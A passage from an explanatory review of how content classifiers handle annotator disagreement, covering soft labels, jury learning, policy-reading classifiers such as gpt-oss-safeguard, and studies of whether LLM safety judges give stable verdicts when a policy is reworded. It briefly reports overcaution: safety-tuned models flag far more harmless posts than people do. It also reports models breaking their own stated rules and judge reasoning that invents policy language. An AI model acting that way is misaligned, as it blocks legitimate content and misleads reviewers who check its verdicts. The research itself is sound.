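Individual annotators' labels remained difficult to predict when there were many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, and the winning system got 28.9% of their labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common label. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest provides no evidence of how well the systems predict new people's judgements, which a deployed filter usually has to do.

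Simpler methods may do as well. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) summarizes an extensive 2025 comparison in which two simple approaches, using soft labels and treating every vote as a separate training example, beat more complex ones. The two are closely related. If seven people label an item "minor" and three label it "adult", the total loss over the ten separate examples is exactly ten times the soft-label loss, provided the model doesn't know who cast each vote.

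### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues start from the objection that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are, so a developer cannot decide whose view should prevail. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer make that decision openly. The method works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label a new item. The design resembles a film recommendation system, and it uses the text, the annotator's identity and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
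2. Specify a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women and six for men.
3. Fill the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predict their votes and combine them. Repeat this with many juries of the same composition.
4. Take the median jury's decision as the verdict, and report how often the other juries decided differently.

Suppose four of the ten annotators who judged the pupil work with teenagers. Only one of those four said "minor", while all six of the others did. Juries drawn evenly from the ten would average 70% of votes for "minor". If the developer gave nine of the twelve seats to people who work with teenagers, the average would fall to about 44% and the usual verdict would be "adult". The developer may have a good reason for that choice, such as believing that these people judge age better, but can't justify it from the votes alone.

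Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave one prediction per comment. Among the racial groups they compared, average prediction error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

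A version that was given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership. This matters because developers will usually choose jurors by group, and two juries with the same demographic makeup can have quite different views. The method therefore samples many juries instead of relying on one.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyze 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their representation in the dataset. On average, their juries changed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but the results don't show that the new decisions were better, because the comments had no correct answers apart from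 people's ratings.

Of these methods, only a jury can represent a deliberate choice about whose judgement counts. But the jurors' judgements are predictions, made without the discussion that a real jury has. The developer can't include groups that are missing from the dataset, and needs personal information about annotators to include the rest. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to exclude the people whom a rule affects most, or to blame the jury for the company's decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least allow outsiders to object.

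### Results on disputed items

None of these methods has made disputed items easy to classify. Lu and colleagues also tested existing language models on the tweets without further training. The commercial models averaged 88% accuracy on unanimous tweets, 72% on 4–1 splits and 57% on 3–2 splits. They tended to answer "offensive", and their accuracy was 46% on tweets that annotators had called inoffensive by three votes to two. The models also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers repeated the question with more randomness, so repetition would not have identified most of the disputed tweets. These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, but newer ones face the same problem with the labels.

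Part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable. Suppose 60% of potential annotators would call each of a large set of posts offensive. Among the posts that five annotators split 3–2, the majority label will be "offensive" 60% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the population's majority view would therefore match the gold label on only 60% of these posts. The best model in the study also scored 60% on the 3–2 splits. The lean toward "offensive" was a real fault, but much of the remaining error may have come from which five people happened to label each post.

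The systems in the 2023 contest had trained on this kind of data, and they did little better. On items with only 40–60% agreement, the 14 best systems were wrong 46% of the time. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the top two systems trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst, so the method alone did not determine success. It is hard to tell what did, because the seven best teams submitted no full papers.

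In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) offer the most direct evidence against expecting much from soft labels. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, in which three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained the same language model in three ways and scored each version against the majority label.

| Training | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Average confidence in errors |
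|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The last column covers errors on posts where annotators were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". Accuracy fell by about 22 points on disputed posts with both hard and soft labels, and by 28 points with one output per annotator.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change the annotation, for example by using a graded scale of harm, and that no training method will recover information missing from the labels. They have some evidence that annotators applied different standards to the same content. Annotators highlighted the words that supported their labels, and 58% of the pairs who disagreed highlighted words that overlapped by at least half. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

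The experiment is weaker evidence against soft labels than it first appears. Three votes give a crude soft label, and in Kohli's study three annotators provided only half of the improvement in identifying disputed items. The per-annotator model averaged its 106 outputs, which could hide the minority views it had learned. Accuracy against the majority label also does not measure what soft labels train a model to do. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) found this mismatch in most papers that introduced methods for learning from disagreement.

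Soft labels did reduce the classifier's confidence in its mistakes, from 0.71 to 0.65. That may be of little use to a developer whose system only acts on the more popular answer, but it is more valuable if the system treats a score of 0.65 differently from one of 0.95, for instance by abstaining at 0.65.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, distinguish two meanings of a classifier's score. One is confidence that the answer is correct, so about 70 of every 100 answers scored 0.7 should be right. The other is an estimate of the share of people who would choose that answer. Soft-label training teaches the classifier to estimate this share, so a score of 0.7 for the pupil means that about seven in ten readers like the annotators would say "minor", not that the pupil has a 70% chance of being one.

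The two numbers can differ even when an age exists. Suppose real pupils in their final year all turn 18 during that school year, with birthdays spread evenly. Halfway through the year, half of them are minors. If 70% of readers label such a pupil "minor" because school suggests childhood, a perfectly trained soft-label classifier will return 0.7 even though the true frequency is 0.5. The developer could find the error by checking birth dates and then correct the scores, but only for real pupils.

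The share also depends on who the readers are. Suppose 90% of parents and 50% of students would call the character a minor. A panel with equal numbers of each gives a soft label of 0.7, although neither group is close to 70%. A panel with three students for every parent gives 0.6. At a threshold of 0.65, the same passage would count as depicting a minor with the first panel but not with the second. Demographic differences like those in DICES therefore affect soft labels as well as majority votes.

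A classifier may also give a score near the middle because its training data included no similar text, even though readers would all agree about it. Baan and colleagues argue that one set of scores cannot represent both this uncertainty and human disagreement well. They recommend using the main scores for human disagreement and a separate method, such as a second model that predicts errors, for the classifier's reliability.

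Neither measure would expose the problem with the story about the person waiting for a train. If all ten annotators picture an adult, the soft label for "minor" is 0, and training encourages the same overconfidence as it would with a hard label. To make the classifier detect that the story doesn't establish the person's age, the developer has to add another output and train it to predict how many annotators said that the text doesn't give enough information.

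## Using a written policy as the label

All the training methods so far start from annotators' votes. A developer can instead write a policy and define the correct answer as whatever follows from it. Under the invented clause that counts school pupils and characters with a stated age under 18 as minors, the pupil in the last year of school is a minor regardless of how many readers would agree. Applying the clause doesn't require knowing the pupil's age, but someone still has to decide what "school pupil" means and whether the passage describes one.

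This approach, called policy-as-label, goes a step beyond prescriptive annotation by giving the written policy directly to the classifier. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy's boundaries from thousands of examples that people labeled under it.

A model's own unwritten rules are a poor substitute for a written policy. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their safety rules. All four gave the same type of rule in only 5 of 45 categories of harm, and the models often broke the rules they had stated.

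### From GPT-4's rubrics to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 as a policy-reading classifier when it released the model in March 2023. One of its prompts described three categories of content, defined the main terms, gave a few labeled examples and presented a new text to classify. The definition of a person included fictional beings with humanlike qualities, such as elves and angels, if the text stated or implied that they were sapient. Without that definition, an annotator could reasonably argue that a rule about people does not apply to an elf.

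Another of OpenAI's rubrics defined a minor as anyone the text stated or implied was under 18, and it counted a son or daughter of unspecified age as a minor. This default for missing ages is explicit but crude, because under a literal reading a company director who visits his mother is a minor unless the story gives his age.

OpenAI also used GPT-4's mistakes to improve its policies. Staff ran a test set through the model and searched the policy for the gap that had led to each error.

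In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and run. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each model takes a policy and the content to classify, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could supply one on fake reviews. Neither would have to train a model, and they could change their rules by editing the policy.

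People's judgements still influence the verdicts through training. OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' correct judgements under a policy. The tool therefore learned how those experts interpret policies, including any habits they share. This hardly matters where a policy is clear, but where informed people could disagree about what it requires, the "correct" verdict is the one OpenAI's experts settled on.

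### What 46.3% accuracy means

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on a private test of what it calls multi-policy accuracy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model that OpenAI adapted | 32.5% |

These low scores come from a strict metric. Each item was paired with several policies, and the model succeeded only if its label matched the gold label under every one. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were. If errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time under each of ten policies would score 46.3%, and so would a model that was right 85.7% of the time under each of five. A developer therefore can't tell from that figure how often the model would misapply a single policy.

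The 3.1-point lead over gpt-5-thinking is modest, though gpt-oss-safeguard is much smaller. The 13.8-point lead over gpt-oss-120b is better evidence that training a model to read policies helps. Results on public tests were mixed. On a 2022 moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot queries, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had 79.3% and gpt-5-thinking had 81.0%. For this test, OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its own policies, so some of the errors may come from differences between that prompt and the standards the dataset's annotators used.

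OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. Its own systems use small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to examine. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

The company also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that does not appear in the policy supplied. Anyone who checks a verdict should look up the clause in the policy itself.

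### Rules or examples

A developer can guide a policy-reading classifier with rules, past decisions, or both. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with past decisions on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labeled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. In the rules condition, the models received up to 3,014 words of policy, made up of label definitions, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. In the examples condition, they received ten earlier moderation decisions for each label and ten safe posts.

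On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing system. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the scores are rough and the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 could come from a single post. The differences in speed and cost are much clearer. Examples made an open-weight model more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of commercial models, because each request had to include many extra posts and images.

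With only the label definitions, models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Without a list of exceptions, a label such as Bluesky's "rude" could apply to a large share of the posts on any social network.

The choice of examples also mattered, and typical violations worked best. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review worked much less well and led to overflagging, which is surprising because lawyers look for the closest precedent. A likely explanation is that the similar examples all came from posts that Bluesky had flagged, so a harmless post was shown with dozens of similar violations and few or no similar posts that Bluesky had allowed. The study did not test this explanation.

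Models trained specifically for safety did worse than general ones. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts when given Bluesky's policy, while its general-purpose counterpart flagged about 10%. The human annotators judged 2.7% of them harmful.

### When the policy changes

Policy-as-label is attractive mainly because a company can change the rule without collecting new labels, but this works only if the classifier's verdicts follow the new text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether they do by pairing each of 265 images with an average of 7.55 sets of policies. Nudity in a medical textbook, for example, may be acceptable under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for a family service. For 262 of the images, the right answer was "allow" under some policies and "block" under others.

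Ordinary accuracy measures hide a model's failure to adapt when the policy changes. If half the items are violations, a model that blocks everything has an F1 of about 67%. Song and colleagues therefore added a Policy Shift Score, which gives credit only when the model correctly handles a change of policy on the same image.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
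| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized guard model, looks respectable by F1 but hardly ever got both sides of a policy change right. Song and colleagues trained their own model on matched pairs, in which the image stays the same and only the policy differs. The loss for each pair is

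L = max(0, m − [s_block − s_allow]),

where s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the image, s_allow is its score under the policy that permits it, and m is a margin. The loss falls to zero only when the first score exceeds the second by at least m, so the model cannot succeed by recognizing that an image looks risky. Performance still depended on familiarity. The 7B model's F1 was 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0 on new ones.

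In Song and colleagues' benchmark, three models recorded what each image contained, a majority vote settled the few differences, and code applied the policy to produce the gold labels. Balagopalan and colleagues found that this shortcut produces more violations than people find when they apply a rule themselves. Human reviewers matched the benchmark's labels about 89% of the time, so it is a better test of following rules to the letter than of judging as a moderator would.

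### Ambiguity in writing and applying rules

Using a written policy as the label removes ambiguity only if the policy has one meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) argues that few policies do, and borrows an explanation from law. Some ambiguity arises when people write a rule, because they use vague words or adopt rules that conflict. Further ambiguity arises when someone applies the rule to a case its writers never considered.

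The clause about school pupils has both problems. "Pupil" could include a retired plumber taking evening classes, which a more careful author would have ruled out. But even a careful author might not have thought of a robot built last year, which is under 18.

He et al. tested how consistently models apply written rules, using 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations had at least one dissenting model. For a rule requiring replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", more than 85% did.

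Legal systems have several remedies for unclear rules. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behavior. Courts also follow earlier decisions (*stare decisis*) and interpret texts using standard principles called canons of construction. He et al. tried versions of two of these remedies.

The five models were given 12 different instructions for interpreting a rule, such as reading it narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. These were tested on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. For some rules, many of the instructions reduced disagreement, but for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few did.

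The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction, and another model proposed new wordings. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the 12 verdicts that gave a particular answer. Entropy is 1 for an even split, about 0.41 for eleven against one, and 0 for unanimity. Rewriting cut the average from 0.413 to 0.033 for a rule about minimizing threats to humanity, and from 0.265 to 0.027 for a rule about torture and cruelty.

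These are large improvements in consistency, but the torture rule suggests that some of them came from requiring less. The original required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbids a reply to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe satisfies the revision, but it is unclear whether it satisfies the original. Many of the original disagreements may have been about such replies. Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the revision no longer requires replies to oppose torture. He and colleagues accept that a more consistent rule may no longer express what its author intended. A company should therefore treat an automatic rewrite as a proposed policy change that someone has to approve.

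### Verdicts that hide an open question

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to the goal of making models agree. It defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model answering based on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, which bypasses the debate through which people would normally settle the matter. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" from the model makes it look clear, and the librarian may never learn that there was anything to decide.

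On this view, disagreement between judge models about what benefits humanity is useful information. It suggests that the rule leaves a moral choice to the models. Rewriting the rule until they agree would hide that choice. Unanimous agreement wouldn't show that the rule had settled the question either, because models with similar training may all apply the same contestable interpretation.

People also decide what ambiguous words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model applies its interpretation at a huge scale, that users tend to treat its answer as final, and that courts and agencies, by contrast, have recognizable procedures for challenging a decision. The point about procedure is the most persuasive. Scale is less distinctive, since a training manual for ten thousand human moderators also spreads one interpretation widely.

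Their paper is a conceptual argument with illustrations, but the Bluesky study supplies some evidence for it. Two models in that study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually gave the same verdict. When they differed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two researchers judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.27). They agreed just 40% of the time on posts that one model labeled rude and the other labeled safe. A developer who used only one of the models would have received one label for each of these posts, with no sign that the opposite label was defensible.

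Not every split reflects a moral disagreement. Some of the 85% for humanity's benefit probably arises because, as with the soup recipe, the rule doesn't sensibly apply to most conversations. A developer therefore has to look at the disputed items before deciding whether to settle a moral question in the policy or just limit its scope.

### The policy-invariance study

If the policy defines the right answer, rewording it without changing its meaning should not change any verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests this on models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. The models judged records of agents' actions against a policy with six criteria, such as not sharing user data beyond what the user had authorized.

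The test has three principles. Verdicts should stay the same when a rewrite preserves the policy's meaning. When a rewrite makes the policy more lenient, verdicts should change from "unsafe" to "safe" and rarely the reverse. Any remaining instability should occur mainly on ambiguous items. The first two principles need to be used together, because a model whose verdicts didn't depend on the policy would satisfy the first but fail the second.

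Weng and colleagues used three kinds of equivalent rewrite. The first changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. The second replaced words with synonyms. The third moved exceptions to the front, so that a ban on sharing private information without verified authorization began by stating when sharing is acceptable.

Three annotators certified each rewrite by comparing it with the original on six points:

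- the force of the rule, such as "must" or "should"
- the behavior it covers
- its exceptions
- who has to justify the action
- the verdict when the evidence is uncertain
- how serious a risk must be to count

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. This procedure is demanding but imperfect. The paper's example of a synonym rewrite replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", but an employer can authorize the release of a file without the consent of the person it describes.

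Judge models also contradict themselves when nothing changes, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers ran the original policy three times per item to measure this noise and subtracted it:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change under the rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun.

In the table, "strict to lenient" is the share of all verdicts that changed when the policy's threshold changed. The last column is the share of flips under equivalent rewrites that occurred on clear items.

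| Judge model | Noise | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Strict to lenient | Flips on clear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

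The abstract gives a maximum excess of 9.1%, for DeepSeek when exceptions were moved, but the full results include a higher figure of 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large frontier model in the study, showed no excess flips, so this problem may shrink as models improve. The other four are small, cheap models of the kind companies use for high volumes.

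In Weng and colleagues' tests of judge models, real changes in a policy's strictness flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, while equivalent rewrites added flips in about 10% of verdicts at worst. These results don't support their conclusion that the models react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. But even a 4% excess is serious for a filter that handles a million items a day, because 40,000 verdicts would depend on the drafter's style.

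The percentages in the last column, 18% to 43%, are shares of all flips, so they do not mean that 43% of clear verdicts were unstable. An item counted as clear if human labelers had given it the same label under a strict and a lenient standard. In the DeepSeek sample, two-thirds of the items with this information were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite in the calculation were equivalent ones. Flips scattered at random would therefore have fallen on clear items under equivalent rewrites about 40% of the time. DeepSeek's 43% indicates that its flips did not concentrate on ambiguous items, although the third principle requires this. The researchers call the range an upper bound because moving an exception might change its emphasis. Without the rewrites that move an exception, the range is 15% to 34%. The excess flip rate on clear items alone is easier to interpret, and it was between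 2.7% and 6.5% for the four small models.

In results given in the appendix, the four small models changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear items when the policy became more lenient, although human labelers had given those items the same label under both standards. The comparison is imperfect because the labelers' instructions were different from the study's strict and lenient policies. But it suggests that the models responded to the policy's general tone and often changed verdicts that should have stayed the same.

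A judge model can also be consistently wrong. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, and the judge labels this unsafe on every run with the original policy. Moving an irrelevant exception in the policy changes the verdict to "safe", which looks correct even though the change is a failure of invariance.

Weng and colleagues combine their measures into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1, but the separate measures are more informative. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips but scores 0.54, lower than GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70, because the score gives heavy weight to the share of flips on clear items.

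### Running the test

A developer can run a version of this test on any policy-reading classifier.

1. Collect at least 200 items, including some that people found clear and some that divided them. By Weng and colleagues' calculation, about 185 items are enough to detect an excess of five percentage points when noise is 5%. Detecting three points takes about 477.
2. Run every item five times under the original policy. Take the majority of the first three verdicts as the reference. The share of the last two verdicts that differ from it is the noise.
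3. Write three rewrites that should mean the same, one with different sentence structure, one with synonyms and one with the exceptions moved. Have three people compare each with the original on the six points, working separately, and discard any rewrite that one of them rejects.
4. Run every item once under each rewrite. If 18 of 200 verdicts differ from the reference and the noise is 4%, the excess is 9% − 4%, or five points. Repeat the calculation for the clear items alone.
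5. Make a real change to the policy, and list in advance which verdicts it should affect. If the author deletes the words about school pupils from the invented clause, the verdict on the pupil should change, while the verdicts on the retired judge and the person waiting for a train should not.
6. Read every clear item that changed in step 4 or changed wrongly in step 5, and look for the words in the policy that could have caused it.

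The second step differs from the study's method. The study measured noise between pairs of runs but compared rewrites with the majority of three runs. If a model calls an item unsafe on 90% of runs, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. Subtracting the larger number overcorrects for noise, which may be why some published excess rates are negative. The rates for the noisier models, including GPT-5.6-sol, may therefore be slightly too low.

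The results apply only to the policy tested. Of the four small models, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips under the study's main policy but the most under a second one. A developer should repeat the test after changing either the policy or the model.

Some companies could run the rewrites permanently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation pipeline that checks each item against several paraphrases of the policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the item to the people who wrote the policy. This is a sensible way to find confusing clauses, but it looks weaker at detecting borderline items, because in Weng and colleagues' study verdicts flipped almost as often on clear items as on ambiguous ones, and the items that flipped differed between models.

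### Repairing a policy

The disputed items from such a test usually show that the policy needs one of a few repairs. If a word has two meanings, the author can define it, as OpenAI did for "person". Defining "pupil" as someone enrolled at a primary or secondary school would exclude the plumber at evening classes.

The policy should state a default for items that lack the evidence a rule needs, such as a presumption for characters of unstated age. The six points for certifying a rewrite are also a good checklist for writing the policy, because an author who can't state the verdict for uncertain evidence has found a gap before any user does.

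A policy can include precedents, which are decided cases given with the decision and the reason. They help where the policy's writer can recognize the right answer but can't state a general rule for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest having the model compare a new item with one example that the policy allows and one that it prohibits. Matched pairs of this kind would avoid the apparent problem in the Bluesky study, where nearly all the examples had the same label. For the clause about pupils, a useful pair might be two passages that differ only in whether the student is in the last year of school or the first year of university.

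A company has to review its old decisions before using them as precedents, or it would preserve its old mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators found no violation in about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had flagged. The company also has to withdraw a precedent when the rule behind it changes.

Every repair makes the policy longer. Bluesky's has about 3,000 words, and Meta's has more than 26,000. On the posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 never cited half of the 177 rules it had received. Many of those rules may have been irrelevant to the posts, but a developer can't assume that adding a clause to the prompt will affect verdicts. Version numbers and review notes belong in a separate file because they can affect verdicts when they shouldn't. In Weng and colleagues' study, adding them to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts before any correction for noise, mostly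 from "safe" to "unsafe".

### What no wording can fix

Definitions resolve ambiguity, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish from vagueness. "Harm" is ambiguous because it can mean physical injury, distress or damage to a reputation, and a policy's author can choose among these. But even after the policy specifies distress, no exact point separates hurtful remarks from distressing ones. The author can draw a sharp line, for example by banning a list of words, but the list will catch some harmless remarks and miss some cruel ones. Adding precedents reduces the range of doubtful cases but doesn't eliminate it.

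A written policy also cannot supply facts that are missing from the item being classified. It can specify what to do when a user's intent is unknown, but it cannot reveal the intent. Similarly, a classifier can apply a default for age perfectly without establishing how old the person waiting for a train is.

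## Evaluating a classifier without gold labels

Developers usually test a classifier by comparing its verdicts with majority votes on new items. If seven of ten annotators call a pupil in the last year of school a minor, "minor" counts as the correct answer. A classifier that matches every majority vote scores 100%, even if three in ten people would disagree with each verdict.

High agreement among annotators doesn't rule this out. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of about 24,000 tweets for which a crowdsourcing platform reported 92% agreement. A majority of annotators labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but they unanimously gave that label to only 1.3%. Roughly three-quarters of the tweets labeled hate speech by majority vote therefore had at least one dissenter. Most of the agreement must have come from the other tweets.

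A majority vote can also depend on the form that annotators fill in.

### Forced choice and response sets

Suppose a form asks annotators whether a comment is toxic and requires exactly one answer, "yes" or "no", which is called forced choice. Of the annotators, 20% consider only "yes" reasonable, 20% consider only "no" reasonable, and 60% would accept either but still have to pick one.

| How often the 60% choose "yes" | Share of "yes" answers | Majority label |
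|---|---|---|
| Four times in five | 20% + 48% = 68% | Toxic |
| One time in ten | 20% + 6% = 26% | Not toxic |

The majority label flips between the two rows, although no annotator's view of the comment changes. The 60% might lean toward "yes" because the instructions stress caution, or toward "no" because they dislike accusing people. A soft label has the same problem, falling from 0.68 to 0.26. Hiring more annotators would only make the estimate of either figure more precise.

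The alternative is to let annotators select every answer they consider reasonable, which is their response set. In both rows, 80% of the response sets contain "yes" and 80% contain "no". (The two shares don't have to add up to 100%.)

Response sets, which let annotators select every label that could apply, can also reveal attributes that the text leaves open. Annotators who would all choose "adult" for a person waiting for a train if limited to one label may select both "adult" and "minor" when allowed to. Some will still select only "adult" out of habit, so the form also needs a question about whether a later chapter could reveal a different age.

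### How a view becomes a recorded answer

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, built a method for testing judge models around this distinction. It treats a recorded answer as the result of three steps:

1. **Interpretation.** Each rater has a stable response set, made up of the answers that the rater would consistently accept when working carefully. The list θ* gives the share of raters with each possible set. For the comment above, it is 0.2 for "yes" only, 0.2 for "no" only and 0.6 for both.
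2. **Error.** A hurried rater may overlook a reasonable answer or select an unreasonable one. The matrix E gives the probability that each stable set turns into each observed set. If one in six of the raters who accept both answers overlooks "no", the shares become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.
3. **Forced choice.** The matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a particular observed set will choose each single answer.

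The distribution of recorded answers is then

O = F(Eθ*).

If raters who see both answers as reasonable choose "yes" one time in ten, the recorded share of "yes" is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Without the errors, it was 0.26.

A developer can't work out the response sets from the recorded answers alone. A result of 68% "yes" could come from the comment in the table, or from one that 68% of raters consider plainly toxic and 32% plainly harmless. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, leaving rater error aside, forced-choice answers determine the response sets only if the form is "fully specified", meaning it tells raters what to do when several answers are reasonable. A yes/no form becomes fully specified if it adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both other answers are reasonable.

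The method assumes that all raters with the same response set choose among its answers at the same rates on a given item, but real raters may not. If cautious people always answer "yes" when in doubt and others always answer "no", a correction estimated on one panel may not work for another.

### Decision consistency and prevalence bias

With response sets, an item counts as toxic if the share of raters who include "toxic" reaches a cutoff, τ. The comment above counts as toxic at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.9, whichever label the undecided raters favor.

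This definition favors caution because it flags a comment that most raters think could reasonably be called toxic, even if most of them would also accept "not toxic". A company that wants to block only plainly toxic comments could instead require that few raters include "not toxic", which would allow such a comment. Response sets make the difference between these rules explicit, but the company still has to choose which to use.

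Guerdan and colleagues then compare a judge model with human raters on two measures. Decision consistency is the share of items that the judge and the raters put on the same side of the cutoff. Prevalence bias is the share of items that the judge rates as toxic minus the share that the human raters rate as toxic.

Suppose the human raters' response sets put 100 of 1,000 comments above the cutoff, and the judge also puts 100 above it, but only 60 comments are in both groups. Prevalence bias is zero because the judge's 40 wrong flags and 40 wrong passes cancel out. Decision consistency is 92%, but a judge that flagged nothing would score 90%. When violations are rare, a developer should also count wrong flags and wrong passes separately.

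### The toxicity experiment

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five judge models on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. The researchers could recover three answers from the data: "very toxic", "toxic", and a combined category for "not toxic" and "hard to say". Each rater had given only one answer, so their response sets, meaning all the answers they would have accepted, are unknown. The researchers therefore varied β, the probability that a rater whose answer fell in the combined category would also have accepted "toxic".

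For the comment in the table, β is about 0.38 in the first row, because 32% of raters answer "no" and 12 of those 32 percentage points come from people who would also accept "yes". In the second row, β is 54/74, or about 0.73.

Developers usually choose a judge by hit rate, the share of items on which the judge's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest hit rate at every value of β. It also had the best decision consistency when β was 0, but Mistral Small had the best when β was 0.3. At that value, a developer who relied on hit rate would have chosen a judge with 34.5% lower decision consistency.

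The result depends heavily on whether 0.3 is realistic. The researchers argue that it is because the two judges closest to the human ratings, Sonnet and Mistral Small, had values of 0.32 and 0.44. The other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11. The judges' values are weak evidence about people, because the paper's central claim is that judges and people may handle such cases differently. The experiment shows how poorly the usual method would perform if people were often willing to accept a second answer, but it doesn't measure how often they are.

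Using response sets to choose a judge did not always identify the better one. When β was 0, Mistral Small scored better than Sonnet on a measure based on response sets, but its decision consistency was 90% worse.

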